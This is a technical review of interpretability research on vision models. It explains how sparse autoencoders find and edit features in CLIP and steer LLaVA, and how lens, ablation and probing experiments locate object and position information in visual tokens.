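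### How a sparse autoencoder works

A CLIP vector has about a thousand numbers, far fewer than the concepts CLIP can recognise. Each number, or neuron, therefore tends to respond to several unrelated things, such as mobile phones and rulers. A sparse autoencoder rewrites the vector as a sum of a few directions from a much longer list. Stevens, Chao and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Scientifically Rigorous Interpretation of Vision Models*, use this version:

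a = ReLU(E(x − b) + e), and x̂ = D·a + b

Here x is the CLIP vector and x̂ the rebuilt one. E and D are learned matrices, b and e are learned offsets, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each number in a is the activation of one feature, and the matching column of D is that feature's direction. Training minimises

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ·Σⱼ aⱼ

The first term rewards accurate reconstruction, and the second penalises activation, so most features stay at zero. Some variants drop the penalty and keep only the K largest activations. Training uses no labels, so a feature has no name until someone looks at the images that activate it.

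Suppose x is (2.0, 1.1), b is zero, and there are three features: "dog" with direction (1, 0), "ball" with (0, 1) and "grass" with (−0.6, −0.8). Let the encoder take the dot product of x with each direction and subtract 0.1. This gives 1.9, 1.0 and −2.18, and ReLU sets the last to zero. The rebuilt vector is (1.9, 1.0), which is 0.1 below x in each coordinate. The sparsity penalty explains this shortfall. With λ at 0.2, the loss is 0.60 for these activations but would be 0.62 for the larger ones that rebuild x exactly.

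To suppress "dog", a researcher sets its activation to zero, and the decoder then gives (0, 1.0). Stevens and colleagues add the original error back, which makes the edited vector (0.1, 1.1). Without that step, every edit would also remove whatever the autoencoder had failed to reconstruct. The edit doesn't weaken "ball" here because its direction is at right angles to the direction for "dog". Tens of thousands of directions can't all be at right angles to each other in a space of about a thousand dimensions, so removing one feature can weaken others.

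### Does each feature stand for one thing?

Pach and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*, score a feature by how much the images that activate it resemble each other:

MS = Σ rₙₘ·sₙₘ / Σ rₙₘ

The sums run over pairs of different images n and m. DINOv2 supplies the similarity s of the two images, and r is the product of the feature's activations on them, rescaled to between 0 and 1. (The formula printed in the paper divides by the number of pairs instead. That would put any feature that responds to few images close to zero, whereas the reported scores go up to 1.)

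A feature might have activations of 1 and 0.8 on two images of parrots and 0.1 on an image of a ruler. If the parrot images have a similarity of 0.9 to each other and 0 to the ruler image, the feature scores 0.73. If its activation on the ruler image were 1, it would score 0.28.

The score matches human judgement fairly well. In 1,000 comparisons, people saw the top images of two features and chose the more focused set. The majority choice matched the score 79% of the time. Agreement was 56% when the two features' scores were within 0.1 of each other and 94% when they differed by more than 0.8.

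In each layer tested, CLIP's best original neuron scored 0.01. With one type of autoencoder, the best features scored at least 0.82 even when there were no more features than entries in the original vector, so sparsity itself helps to separate concepts. With 64 times as many features, the best score was 1.00, but a feature that responds only to two near-identical photographs would get the same score. Greater sparsity also makes the autoencoder's reconstruction less accurate. It explained 67% of the variance in CLIP's vectors with 20 active features per vector, and 31% with one.

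### Steering LLaVA through CLIP

To steer LLaVA-1.5, Pach and colleagues trained an autoencoder with 65,536 features on patch vectors from layer 22 of CLIP, the layer that supplies LLaVA's input. They set one feature to a chosen value α in every patch, decoded the patches and passed them on, leaving the language model unchanged.

In one test, LLaVA received a blank white image and a request for a short love poem. Raising a "pencil" feature gradually gave the poem attributes of pencils, until it was about nothing else. In another test, LLaVA received a photograph of knives and strawberries on a cutting board. As a "knife" feature was pushed below zero, LLaVA first mistook the knives for wooden utensils and then left them out, while still mentioning the board and the strawberries.

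In a broader test, the team set one feature at a time to 100 and asked the model for a one-word description. They used CLIP to measure how well the answer matched the 16 images that most activate the feature.

| Input | Without steering | With steering |
|---|---|---|
| White image, 1,000 features | 0.212 | 0.259 |
| 1,000 ImageNet images, 10 features | 0.211 | 0.263 |

On this scale, correct pairs of images and class names score 0.283 and random pairs score 0.185. Steering therefore closed roughly two-thirds of the gap between the scores of the unsteered answers and those of the correct names.

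The edit clearly gets a concept into the answer, but a one-word answer doesn't show whether the edit preserved the rest of the image's content. The poem suggests that a strong edit can override the user's request. For the photograph of the dog and the red ball, raising "cat" this way would also raise it in the patches over the ball. The method also discards the rebuilding error, which Stevens and colleagues add back.

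Stevens and colleagues checked the rest of the image more directly. They trained a classifier to label each patch of a scene from DINOv2's vectors, then suppressed a "sand" feature in all patches. The labels for sandy areas changed to "earth, ground" and "water", and the other labels barely changed. In CLIP, suppressing "blue feathers" in a photograph of a blue jay changed the predicted species to Clark's nutcracker, a similar bird without the blue. These edits are closer to the standard for editability, but the researchers found the features by hand and reported examples instead of a success rate.

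### How many features steer?

In *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders*, Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025) measured how common such features are. They used a smaller CLIP model with 12 layers, numbered 0 to 11, and autoencoders with 49,152 features. For each feature, they set its activation to 150 in every patch and recorded how CLIP's probabilities changed over a vocabulary of 5,000 words. They based their steerability score on the squared changes. A feature that spreads all the probability evenly over n words scores about 1/n, so meeting their threshold of 0.10 means the effect is concentrated on roughly ten words or fewer.

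At layer 11, 1,322 of the 12,000 features tested (11%) passed the threshold. About 100 of them moved all the probability to a single word, such as "dragon". Across the deeper layers, 10 to 15% of features were steerable.

A similar share of CLIP's original neurons can be steered, so the autoencoder's advantage comes from having 64 times as many features as there are neurons. In a quarter of layer 11, features gave access to about 550 of the 5,000 words and neurons to about 50. This is only about 11 times as many words, so each feature contributes less on average than each neuron.

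Joseph and colleagues suggest several reasons why most features fail this test. Some may not affect CLIP's output. Others may work only in combination, so that raising one alone produces a vector unlike any that CLIP normally computes. The vocabulary may also lack the right word. For example, one feature promoted "sand", "desert", "beach" and "ground" rather than a single word, which suggests a coherent concept with no exact name in the list. The 11% figure may therefore underestimate how many features have a meaningful effect.

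It could also overestimate the number of clean concepts. The score depends only on how many words gain probability, so a feature that promoted "carrot" and "organization" equally would score as well as one that promoted two names for the same animal. The team proposes a second measure that accounts for the distances between words, but leaves its full evaluation to later work.

### Removing a misleading cue

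Suppressing features can also show whether CLIP relies on them. In CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits, blond hair can mislead CLIP when it classifies people as men or women. In Waterbirds, a set of bird pictures pasted onto new backgrounds, the background can mislead it when it classifies birds as waterbirds or landbirds. Joseph and colleagues found the features that were more active when the misleading cue was present and set them to zero. The table shows accuracy (%) for the group of images on which CLIP did worst. The strict rule selects features that improve both this group's accuracy and overall accuracy, while the relaxed rule allows a drop of up to 4% in other groups.

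| Images and rule | Best layer | No edit | Chosen features removed | Chosen neurons removed | Random features removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA, strict | 7 | 77.8 | 81.1 | 77.8 | 77.8 |
| CelebA, relaxed | 9 | 77.8 | 86.7 | 77.8 | 77.8 |
| Waterbirds, strict | 2 | 22.4 | 24.6 | 22.4 | 22.4 |
| Waterbirds, relaxed | 5 | 22.4 | 36.6 | 22.4 | 22.4 |

Removing random features as a control did almost nothing, which makes this some of the better evidence that CLIP uses particular features. The gains under the strict rule are small, though. The CelebA scores move in steps of about 0.56 points, which implies a group of 180 portraits, so the rise from 77.8 to 81.1 is only six more correct answers. Reporting the best of 12 layers and several autoencoders also makes a lucky result more likely. The gains are larger under the relaxed rule, but CLIP still misclassifies most of the worst Waterbirds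 group, which is worse than guessing.

The best layers were 7 to 9 for hair and 2 to 5 for backgrounds. Joseph and colleagues suggest that diffuse features such as backgrounds are easier to isolate in early layers, before CLIP mixes them with other features.

The third task concerned misleading written labels. If someone writes "tiger" on a photograph of something else, CLIP may answer "tiger". Removing 495 features associated with such writing from the last layer raised accuracy on three benchmarks from 0.66 to 0.72, from 0.63 to 0.67 and from 0.54 to 0.79. It lowered ordinary ImageNet accuracy by 0.7 points. An existing defence, which adds a learned token to the text prompt, scored 0.73, 0.66 and 0.83. Combining the two gave 0.73, 0.67 and 0.88, so removing the features evidently fixes some errors on the third benchmark that the learned token does not.

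### Building sparsity into training

Qin, Venhoff and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse CLIP*, trained a CLIP model to produce sparse features directly. They kept CLIP's contrastive loss but lengthened the model's final vector 72-fold, to 55,296 numbers, and applied ReLU so that none could be negative. In small trials, ReLU alone lowered accuracy, and lengthening the vector alone did not produce sparsity.

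The sparser of their two full-size models activates only 0.47% of its features for a typical input. It scored 77.0% on ImageNet, compared with 78.0% for an ordinary CLIP model trained for comparison, and the two had the same average over six classification tests. The sparse model was worse at matching images with captions, ranking the right image first 41.8% of the time, while the ordinary model did so 45.5% of the time. Qin and colleagues suspect that the sparse model concentrates on the main subject, whereas captions often mention several, as a caption for the photograph of the dog and the ball might.

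Most of the model's features respond to both images and words, so the team could name a feature after the words that activate it most. They connected the model to the language model Llama 3.1 8B and trained the combination to answer questions about images. On all 50,000 ImageNet validation images, they set the strongest features for the correct label to zero and raised those for a randomly chosen label.

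Their steering scores measure how close the answer is in meaning to each label. As the edit became stronger, answers moved away from the correct label and towards the new one. When many features were raised to high strength, however, the model began to produce abnormally long answers, which the team counts as corruption. They recommend raising only one or two features to a strength of 2. This test is more systematic than the pencil poem and swaps one concept for another, but it still measures only the main subject.

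The method requires training a new encoder, so it can't explain the CLIP model inside LLaVA. The longer vector also adds 14% to the vision network's parameters, and Qin and colleagues have not determined how much of the performance comes from those parameters rather than from sparsity.

### Turning edited vectors into pictures

A decoded picture can show changes that a one-word answer would not. In *Image Reconstruction as a Tool for Feature Analysis*, Allakhverdov, Tarasov and colleagues (2025) trained a network to rebuild photographs from the patch vectors of a frozen SigLIP2 encoder. They then looked for a change to the vectors that would swap red and blue in the rebuilt picture.

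If f is a patch vector from the original image and f* the vector from the same image with its red and blue channels swapped, they wanted a matrix Q with

f* ≈ Q·f, where QᵀQ = I and Q·Q = I

The first condition means that Q preserves the lengths of vectors, and the second means that swapping twice restores the original. If a patch vector had just two numbers, red plus blue and red minus blue, Q would keep the first and reverse the sign of the second.

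The team estimated Q from 1,024 images and applied it to new ones. The resulting pictures were almost identical to those decoded from images with swapped colours. The network that rebuilds the pictures had never trained on the swap, so the result supports the idea that SigLIP2 encodes colour in this simple form. Similar linear maps reduced blue and added colour to greyscale photographs. Adding colour worked best for things with predictable colours, such as skin, grass and sky.

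Applying Q to every patch turns the red ball blue but also changes every other red or blue thing in the picture. Because Q acts on each patch separately, one could try applying it only to the patches over the ball. This would be an alternative to replacing the object in CLIP's summary vector, the method described earlier, which needs a separate vector for "blue ball". This local edit may not work cleanly, because attention has already mixed information between patches.

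A method called DiDAE edits concepts instead of colour channels. Bender, Kunz and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models*, take an image's vector z from a frozen encoder and change the activation of feature k from cₖ to c′ₖ:

z′ = z + (c′ₖ − cₖ)·vₖ

where vₖ is the feature's direction. A diffusion model then draws a picture from z′, using a noise pattern recovered from the original photograph to keep the rest similar. The directions can come from a sparse autoencoder, from labelled attributes or from the directions of greatest variance.

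Bender and colleagues used this to study a classifier that distinguishes freight cars from passenger cars. They edited features of a CLIP encoder, generated pictures from the edited features with a diffusion model, and checked whether the classifier, which reads DINOv3's vectors, changed its prediction. Editing the "tracks" feature often changed the prediction, although tracks don't determine the type of car. Retraining with these pictures raised the average accuracy over groups with and without tracks from 96.4% to 97.2%. Editing CLIP's features therefore revealed a feature that a separate model uses. But the diffusion model might also change details outside the edit, and the classifier could be responding to those.

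### When a feature has the wrong name

The same pictures showed that several automatically assigned names were misleading. Features called "bin" and "travelling" changed the body of the railway car. "Tracks" stood for a central view down a receding track, not for rails in general. Someone who relied on the names might have discarded "bin" as irrelevant, even though the classifier is supposed to use the car's body.

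Looking at a few images can also mislead. Stevens and colleagues found a CLIP feature that responds to Rio de Janeiro, the Brazilian flag and a pavement pattern from Copacabana, but not to Machu Picchu or the Argentinian flag. The closest DINOv2 feature also responds to Brazilian pictures, but the ImageNet images that activate it most are of lamps.

Stevens and colleagues conclude that captions give CLIP more abstract concepts than DINOv2 learns from images alone. That may be true of countries, but DINOv2 also learns some broad categories. In *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models*, Olson, Hinck and colleagues (2025) compared DINOv2's features with WordNet, a dictionary that arranges concepts in a hierarchy. They looked for features that respond to nearly all the ImageNet classes under one heading, such as whales or woodwind instruments. Of 491,520 features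 across all layers, 479 covered more than 99% of a heading's classes, compared with 6 of the same number of random directions. Such matches are therefore real but very rare, and most features need a closer check before anyone names them.

One such check is to compare edited and unedited pictures. Another is to test a proposed name on similar things that should not activate the feature, as with Machu Picchu.

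### Image and text directions for the same concept

CLIP places images and captions in a shared space, but Lee, Kwon and colleagues (2026) found in *Same Concept, Different Directions* that the same concept often lies along different directions for images and for captions. They trained one autoencoder on image vectors and another on caption vectors, then paired features that tended to be active on matching images and captions. The two "baseball" directions were about 55 degrees apart (a cosine distance of 0.42), and the two "policeman" directions were about 60 degrees apart (0.50).

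An autoencoder trained on both kinds of vector therefore has a reason to learn two features for one concept. If it used only one, its best choice would be the direction halfway between them. For two unit directions with cosine ρ, the share of squared length that it would fail to rebuild is

sin²(θ/2) = (1 − ρ)/2

where θ is the angle between them. For baseball, ρ is 0.58, so a single feature would lose 21%.

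Lee and colleagues propose keeping two autoencoders and matching their features afterwards. When they used the matched features to find the right caption for an image, the first result was correct 16.0% of the time, compared with 6.1% for one shared autoencoder. Steering image vectors towards a concept chosen from captions also retrieved suitable images more reliably. The 16% is still low. In Qin and colleagues' tests, a larger CLIP model using its ordinary vectors found the right caption 56.4% of the time.

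In *Cross-Modal Redundancy and the Geometry of Vision–Language Embeddings*, Dhimoïla, Fel and colleagues (2026) defend shared features. They add a small term to the loss that rewards a feature for being active on both an image and its caption. They find that shared features account for almost all of CLIP's ability to match images with captions, and that removing features specific to images or to text hardly affects retrieval.

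This also helps with edits. One way to turn a ruby into a sapphire is to add the text vector for "is not red but blue" to the ruby's image vector, but the result looks unlike any real image vector. Adding only the text's shared features brought such edits closer to real images. Their score (lower is better) fell from 0.97 to 0.77 for CLIP and from 0.99 to 0.61 for SigLIP2.

Lee and colleagues also tried this loss, and it lowered their caption retrieval from 6.1% to 4.7%. The two teams used different kinds of autoencoder and different training data, which may explain the disagreement. Both could also be partly right if each direction for "baseball" combines a part shared by images and text with a part specific to one of them. If these parts are all at right angles to each other, a cosine of 0.58 would mean that 58% of each direction's squared length is shared. Some of the gap may also be measurement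 error, since Dhimoïla and colleagues note that autoencoders often find quite different features when trained from a different random seed.

The mismatch matters most when someone uses text to choose or name an image feature. The pencil experiment avoided it by identifying the feature from images.

### The missing comparison with reconstruction tokenizers

The encoders edited here, CLIP, SigLIP2 and DINOv2, are all semantic. The evidence shows that changing one feature can change an output as intended, and in a few examples this leaves the rest of the image nearly untouched. No large test has replaced one object with another and measured both the new object and everything that should have stayed the same.

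The closest comparable test on a reconstruction tokenizer is in CORTEX, which partly succeeded in turning one bird into another by replacing codes. But that test used a different search method, images and measures, so it can't show whether VQGAN is harder to edit than CLIP.

Quantisation would also complicate a direct comparison. Nearby vectors often receive the same code, so a weak edit before the quantiser could disappear, while a slightly stronger one could switch the vector to a code that differs in several ways at once. The two versions of UniTok that Li, Wang and colleagues trained, one with a caption loss and one without, would allow a fairer test. Researchers could train the same sparse autoencoder on each before quantisation, make edits of equal size, and measure the decoded pictures with and without the quantiser.

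## Where object information sits in language models fed by semantic encoders

Raising a "pencil" feature in all of CLIP's patch vectors changed what LLaVA wrote, but an edit to every patch can't show which visual tokens the language model relies on for a particular object. Experiments that read, remove and rearrange visual tokens mostly support the idea that the model identifies an object from the tokens over it. In the photograph of the dog and the red ball, for example, the word "dog" would depend on the tokens over the dog. The experiments give much less support to the idea that the model also uses those tokens to work out where the object is.

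### Reading a visual token as words

A lens translates an internal vector into words. The logit lens, which the blogger nostalgebraist introduced in 2020, borrows the matrix U that a language model uses after its last layer to score every vocabulary item as the next word. The lens applies this matrix to the vector h at any position and layer:

score(w) = U_w·h, and p(w) = exp(score(w)) / Σᵥ exp(score(v))

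where U_w is the row of U for word w. Suppose the token over the dog's ear has the vector (2, 1) at layer 20, and the rows of U are (1, 0.5) for "dog", (0.5, 0.5) for "grass" and (−0.5, 1) for "ball". The scores are 2.5, 1.5 and 0, so "dog" gets a probability of 0.69 and the lens reads the token as "dog".

The embedding lens measures the cosine similarity between h and each row of the model's input embedding table.

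Both lenses therefore compare a vector from the middle of the network with vectors from its input or output end. The logit lens also tends to give the word that might come next. *LatentLens* (Krojer, Nayak and colleagues, 2026) shows this with a picture of written text, where the logit lens gave "potato" for a token and the paper's own method gave "couch".

The LatentLens method compares visual tokens with words in context. It first runs each language model on about three million short descriptions from Visual Genome, a collection of images with captioned regions, and stores the words' vectors at eight layers, keeping at most 20 per vocabulary item and layer. To read a visual token, LatentLens finds the five stored vectors with the highest cosine similarity to it, from any of the eight layers, and returns the phrases they came from. For example, a token over a church tower matched "clocks"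 in a phrase about a large tower with clocks. By the middle layers, the vector for "clocks" also contains information about the tower, so a match can be more specific than a single word.

Across 15 multimodal models and all the layers tested, LatentLens gave a relevant reading for 68% of visual tokens, the embedding lens for 32% and the logit lens for 24%. The logit lens did best near the output, reaching 60 to 80% in the late layers of models built on the language model OLMo.

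These percentages depend on judgments by GPT-5. It was given the picture with a box around the token and its eight neighbours, along with five candidate words, and passed the token if at least one word was related. Krojer and colleagues also labelled 1,020 cases, and GPT-5 agreed with them on 84.4%. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and is 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.68.

The judge is thus fairly reliable, but the standard is lenient, because a word passes even if it describes something elsewhere in the picture. In one variant, the team trained the projector only to help the language model tell whether an object was at the top or the bottom of a picture. The share of readable tokens fell by 34 points, to 38%, and the nearest words had nothing in common with the original ones. Some of that 38% may reflect real information, and some may only reflect how easy it is for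 one of five words to pass.

The abstract of *LatentLens* also states that most visual tokens are readable in every model, but the paper's results contradict this. On average, 55 to 62% of visual tokens were readable in LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen2-VL, but only 33 to 35% were readable in the larger LLaVA-NeXT-34B and Qwen2.5-VL-32B.

### The encoder that never saw text

In a controlled comparison of nine of the 15 models, Krojer and colleagues paired each of three encoders (CLIP, SigLIP and DINOv2) with each of three language models, froze both, and trained only the small network between them to produce captions. With every encoder, they could use LatentLens to interpret roughly 60 to 85% of the visual tokens at nearly every layer.

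The result for DINOv2 is surprising because it learned from images alone. Its readable tokens suggest that it already separates visual content in a way that a small network can translate into the language model's vectors. They don't mean that DINOv2 discovered words, since that network learned from captions. For CLIP with OLMo, a single matrix worked as well as the three-layer network, so the translation can be very simple.

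The encoders' tokens were all readable, but the encoders were not equally useful for captioning. On a scale from 1 to 10, a model-based judge gave captions from the CLIP and SigLIP versions an average of 6.8 and those from the DINOv2 versions 4.4. Text in the images may account for part of the gap. LatentLens often recovered the exact words in a picture from CLIP's tokens, but it recovered generic words such as "screenshot" from DINOv2's.

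All three encoders are semantic and continuous, so the comparison provides no evidence about reconstruction tokenizers. It shows that an encoder does not need to be trained on captions to produce readable tokens, as long as captions enter the training somewhere before the language model.

### Why the tokens resemble middle layers

Visual tokens at the input tended to match word vectors from layers 8 to 16 better than those from the first layers. Krojer and colleagues call this the Mid-Layer Leap. The projector seems to produce vectors that resemble words after several layers of processing, which explains why the embedding lens misses so much.

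In *What Do Visual Tokens Really Encode?*, Fan, Tong and colleagues (2026) reached a similar conclusion by training versions of LLaVA-1.5 in which the visual tokens skipped the early layers of the language model. The model averaged 53.3 across a set of benchmarks when the tokens entered at layer 5 and 51.3 when they entered at layer 10, compared with 52.7 for the ordinary model. Evidently, little of the processing that the first few layers do on visual tokens is necessary for the rest of the model.

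Fan and colleagues also found that about 40% of LLaVA-1.5's visual tokens are nearly the same from one image to the next, so they carry almost no information about the particular image. Removing the largest group of these, about 30% of all tokens, raised the benchmark average by one point, whereas removing the same number of the remaining tokens lowered it by 2.6 points. The other 60% or so is close to the share of tokens that LatentLens can interpret in that model, though this could be a coincidence.

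A stricter measure is the share of tokens over an object that give the object's own name. Using the embedding lens, Fan and colleagues found the annotated label among the five nearest words for only about 2% of the tokens inside an object's box at the input, and about 10% after layer 7. In *Towards Interpreting Visual Information Processing in Vision-Language Models*, Neo, Ong and colleagues (2024) used the logit lens on pictures with large objects and counted only the top word. At the best layer for each picture, 23.7% of the object's tokens gave the right class in LLaVA-1.5, and 6.5% in Qwen2-VL-2B.

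These figures are compatible with LatentLens's 68%. A token over a sweater may give "diamond" for its pattern, which counts as a relevant reading but isn't the class name. In the photograph of the dog, a token over the ear might yield "fur", "brown" or "ear", and only a minority of tokens would yield "dog".

### Removing an object's tokens

Reading information with a lens does not show that the model uses it, and Krojer and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test whether it does. Neo and colleagues tested this by replacing some of LLaVA's visual tokens with an average token computed from many unrelated images. They used pictures in which the target object covered about 13 of the 576 patches, and kept only those where the model named the object in the original but not after they hid it with noise. The table shows the percentage of LLaVA-1.5's initially correct answers that became wrong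 after the replacement.

| Tokens replaced (average number) | Describing the image | "Is there a ...?" | Questions such as "What is on the bed?" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object (13) | 33 | 15 | 33 |
| Object and its immediate neighbours (33) | 72 | 51 | 87 |
| Highest influence by gradient (40) | 49 | 36 | 50 |
| Random (40) | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Register tokens (3) | 5 | 0 | 3 |

The object's own tokens matter far more than random ones, but neighbouring tokens matter too. CLIP's attention has probably copied some of the object's content into them, and a mask drawn on a coarse grid will miss some of the object's edges. The percentages are rough. In the first two columns, the results for the object's tokens change in steps of about 2.6 points, which implies only about 40 images. LLaVA-Phi, a smaller model that the team tested on more images, showed the same pattern, with losses of 83, 86 and 96% for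 the object and its neighbours.

The last row tests the rival idea that LLaVA relies on a summary of the whole picture. Earlier work suggested that such a summary is held in register tokens, a few background tokens of unusually large magnitude that vision transformers such as CLIP produce. Removing these tokens hardly hurt LLaVA's performance, which suggests that it does not rely on them. A finding by Fan and colleagues may explain why. In CLIP, the large tokens of different images have a cosine similarity above 0.99, so they can hold little information about any one picture.

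In *Mechanisms of Object Localization in Vision–Language Models*, Schaumlöffel, Vilas and Roig (2026) repeated the test on more images and on a newer model, InternVL-3.5, and also asked the models to draw a box around the object. To exclude guesses from context, they painted the object out of a copy of each picture and kept only objects that the models recognised in the original but not in the copy. In the table, naming is the percentage of objects that the model listed, and the box score is the percentage of predicted boxes that overlapped enough with the true box, averaged over three overlap thresholds.

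| Change to the visual tokens | LLaVA-1.5-7B: naming | LLaVA-1.5-7B: box | InternVL-3.5: naming | InternVL-3.5: box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.1 | 35.3 | 83.3 | 72.6 |
| Object's tokens replaced | 19.4 | 5.9 | 33.2 | 11.3 |
| Object and immediate neighbours replaced | 11.3 | 0.7 | 23.7 | 3.8 |
| Random 16% replaced | 56.4 | 33.7 | 83.0 | 70.5 |
| Tokens shuffled within the object | 58.4 | 35.3 | 83.2 | 37.7 |
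| All tokens shuffled | 62.4 | 1.9 | 81.2 | 4.7 |

The object's tokens made up only 8% of the total in LLaVA and 10 to 13% in InternVL, so the control, which replaced a random 16%, replaced more tokens than the object occupied. InternVL, the newer model, depends on the object's tokens just as LLaVA does. Yet the models could still name a third or more of the objects they had originally named after those objects' own tokens were replaced. Context alone is unlikely to explain all of these cases, because the models failed when the object was painted out of the image. Some of the information about the object must therefore lie in the surrounding tokens.

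### From the object's tokens to the answer

Neo and colleagues used attention knockout to trace how object information reaches the last position in the prompt, where LLaVA predicts its answer. When they blocked attention from that position to the object's tokens and their neighbours at every layer, the model kept 67% of its accuracy on questions such as "What is on the bed?". Replacing the same tokens had left only 13%. Much of the information must therefore reach the last position indirectly, most likely through the question's tokens, which can attend to the object's tokens and pass the information on.

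Neo and colleagues also tested whether LLaVA gathers image information in its last row of visual tokens before answering. Blocking the other visual tokens from reaching that row had no effect, so LLaVA does not gather the information there, unlike Chameleon, which gathers it in its end-of-image token.

Schaumlöffel and colleagues blocked every later position from reading the object's tokens. This did the most damage in the early and middle layers of LLaVA and in the middle and late layers of InternVL. They then copied the output of single attention heads (the parallel attention units in each layer) from a run with the object into a run without it. Only a few heads helped to restore the right answer, and the heads that mattered most for naming the object were largely different from those that mattered most for drawing a box around it. Disabling the naming heads also ruined the boxes, which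 suggests that the model identifies an object before it locates it.

### Where the object is

The shuffling rows in the table show that naming an object depends on the content of its tokens, not their position. After a full shuffle scatters the dog's tokens across the picture, the models name objects about as well as before but, as expected, the boxes they predict are completely wrong.

In LLaVA, shuffling only the tokens within the object did not make the predicted boxes less accurate. Schaumlöffel and colleagues conclude that the tokens work as a container, in which any arrangement of dog tokens marks out the dog. When they copied object tokens into the surrounding ring, the predicted boxes grew to match. They describe the effect of shuffling within the object as slight, but in InternVL it cut the box score almost by half, so the container account fits LLaVA much better than InternVL, the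 newer model.

A full shuffle moves each vector intact, including any position information it holds, so boxes based on that information should have survived. LLaVA and InternVL apparently rely on a token's place in the input sequence instead. Results from linear probes are consistent with this. A token's row and column could be decoded in the encoder's early layers but hardly at its end, and could be decoded again by about layer 12 of LLaVA's language model and layer 7 of InternVL's.

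Cui, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision–Language Models*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion about other models. To study the order of objects, they showed the models pictures of three coloured squares in a row or column and asked for the colour of the square beside a given one. They trained probes on the squares' own tokens to distinguish first, middle and last. When they applied the same probes to the background, they found a pattern of strips, in which tokens above and below the left square also carried the signal for "left".

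To test whether the model uses these strips, the team took one picture with a red square on the left and a blue one on the right, and a second picture with the two swapped. They copied the tokens from the right side of the second picture into the left side of the first, and those from the left side into the right. Each side kept its colour, but the red tokens on the left now came from the right of the second picture. If the tokens carry left-right order, the model should answer "blue" when asked about the left square.

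In Qwen2-VL-7B, copying only the squares' tokens did not reliably change the answer. Copying the squares together with their background strips did, both at the input and at any layer up to about 24. Four other models behaved similarly. A strip contains many more tokens than a square, which could partly explain its stronger effect, but the answer changed in the direction expected from the order signal. This direction also means that the signal inside the vectors overrode the tokens' position in the sequence.

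The two papers tested different models and different kinds of location. Predicting a bounding box requires exact coordinates, while answering a question about left and right requires only the order of the objects, which a vector may still encode after losing the exact row and column. Neither paper ran the other's test on its own models, so it isn't clear how much of the disagreement comes from the task and how much from the encoder.

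The language model can also work out the order by itself. Cui and colleagues removed the encoder's signal by replacing each square's tokens with those of a same-coloured square in the middle of an otherwise empty picture, and the background tokens with those of an empty picture. Accuracy fell substantially but stayed above chance. Copying the squares' tokens alone now changed the answer, but only in layers 11 to 20. In those layers, the language model had evidently built its own order signal and placed it in the squares' tokens.

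The signal also matters in ordinary photographs. The team added the probes' directions to all visual tokens of photographs from COCO and asked how two objects stood to each other:

| Added to every visual token | Gemma-3-4B: accuracy | Qwen2-VL-2B: accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 53% | 60% |
| Random directions | 57% | 65% |
| Order directions | 72% | 82% |

This corrected 40% of Gemma's errors and 54% of Qwen's, compared with 10% and 13% for random directions. A vector that is the same for every token can't encode which object is on the left, so it presumably makes the model rely more on the order information already there. It might also just push the model towards another answer. The figures in the table come from choosing the strength separately for each picture, which would make that easier. Two results count against this second explanation: the gains persisted when the team chose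 the strength on other pictures, and directions for left and right corrected errors about above and below almost as well as the matching directions did.

### Causal tracing inside the encoder

If the order of objects spreads into the background, perhaps their identity does too. Kumar S, Bhatt and Singh (2026), in *Where To Look?*, looked for this inside CLIP. They corrupted a picture, restored the original vector of a single token at a single layer, and measured how much of the similarity between picture and caption returned:

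Γ = (s_restored − s_corrupted) / (s_original − s_corrupted)

A token with Γ near 1 restores the whole score by itself. Across 100 samples, Γ had almost no correlation (0.062) with how well the token's patch overlapped the box around the object described in the caption. In larger multimodal models, the correlations ranged from about −0.02 to 0.09. The team concludes that tokens can matter a great deal without lying on the object.

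The overlap measure weakens this conclusion. It divides the area the patch and the box share by the total area they cover, so a patch entirely inside a box the size of 20 patches scores only 0.05. One of the paper's main examples of a poorly placed token has an overlap of 0.049, so its patch could lie entirely inside the box. But some of the most influential tokens had no overlap at all, which the choice of measure can't explain.

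A patch's influence inside the encoder also differs from its influence on the language model. A background patch in an early layer can affect CLIP's output because later layers pass its content to other patches. Neo and colleagues removed tokens after CLIP had finished this mixing, by which time most of what LLaVA needed to name an object was in the tokens on or next to it. The results of Kumar S and colleagues are preliminary, but both findings can be right.

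### The right evidence and a wrong answer

A model can also hold the right information in the right place and still answer wrongly. *Encoded but Unused* (Veikherman, Ventura and colleagues, 2026) estimated how often this happens when LLaVA-1.6-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B answer questions about an object's colour, material or shape.

Their probe builds on the logit lens. For the red ball, it calculates, for each visual token over the ball, what share of the words for other colours rank below "red". If "red" outranks 9 of 10, the token scores 0.9. The probe averages these scores over the ball at each layer, and a small classifier combines the averages to predict whether the evidence for "red" is present. A second classifier uses attention to check that the model has located the ball. The visual tokens come before the question in the input and can't attend to it, so any evidence in them comes from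 the picture.

By this measure, the evidence for the correct answer was present in 84.4% of LLaVA's errors and 70.0% of Qwen's. The probe can be wrong, so Veikherman and colleagues also derived a lower bound. Let μ be the true share of errors with the evidence present. The probe misses at least the errors without evidence, multiplied by the rate at which it correctly reports that nothing is there. That rate is unknown, so the team assumed that it is no lower than the rate at which the probe finds nothing after they add noise to the object. This gives

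μ ≥ 1 − (misses on the original pictures) / (misses on the noisy pictures)

For LLaVA, the probe missed 15.6% of the errors on the original pictures. The published bound of 77.5% implies that it missed about 69% of the errors on the noisy pictures. The bound for Qwen is 61.0%.

The assumption could fail if the probe infers the answer from the kind of object. A visual token might have lost a banana's colour but still represent a banana, and the probe could then predict "yellow" without any evidence of colour from the picture. Noise would hide the banana as well as its colour, so testing the probe on noise would underestimate how often this happens. The test also checks only the correct answer. If a token supports both "red" and "orange", the probe may detect "red" even though the ambiguity that led to the model's error was already in the visual tokens.

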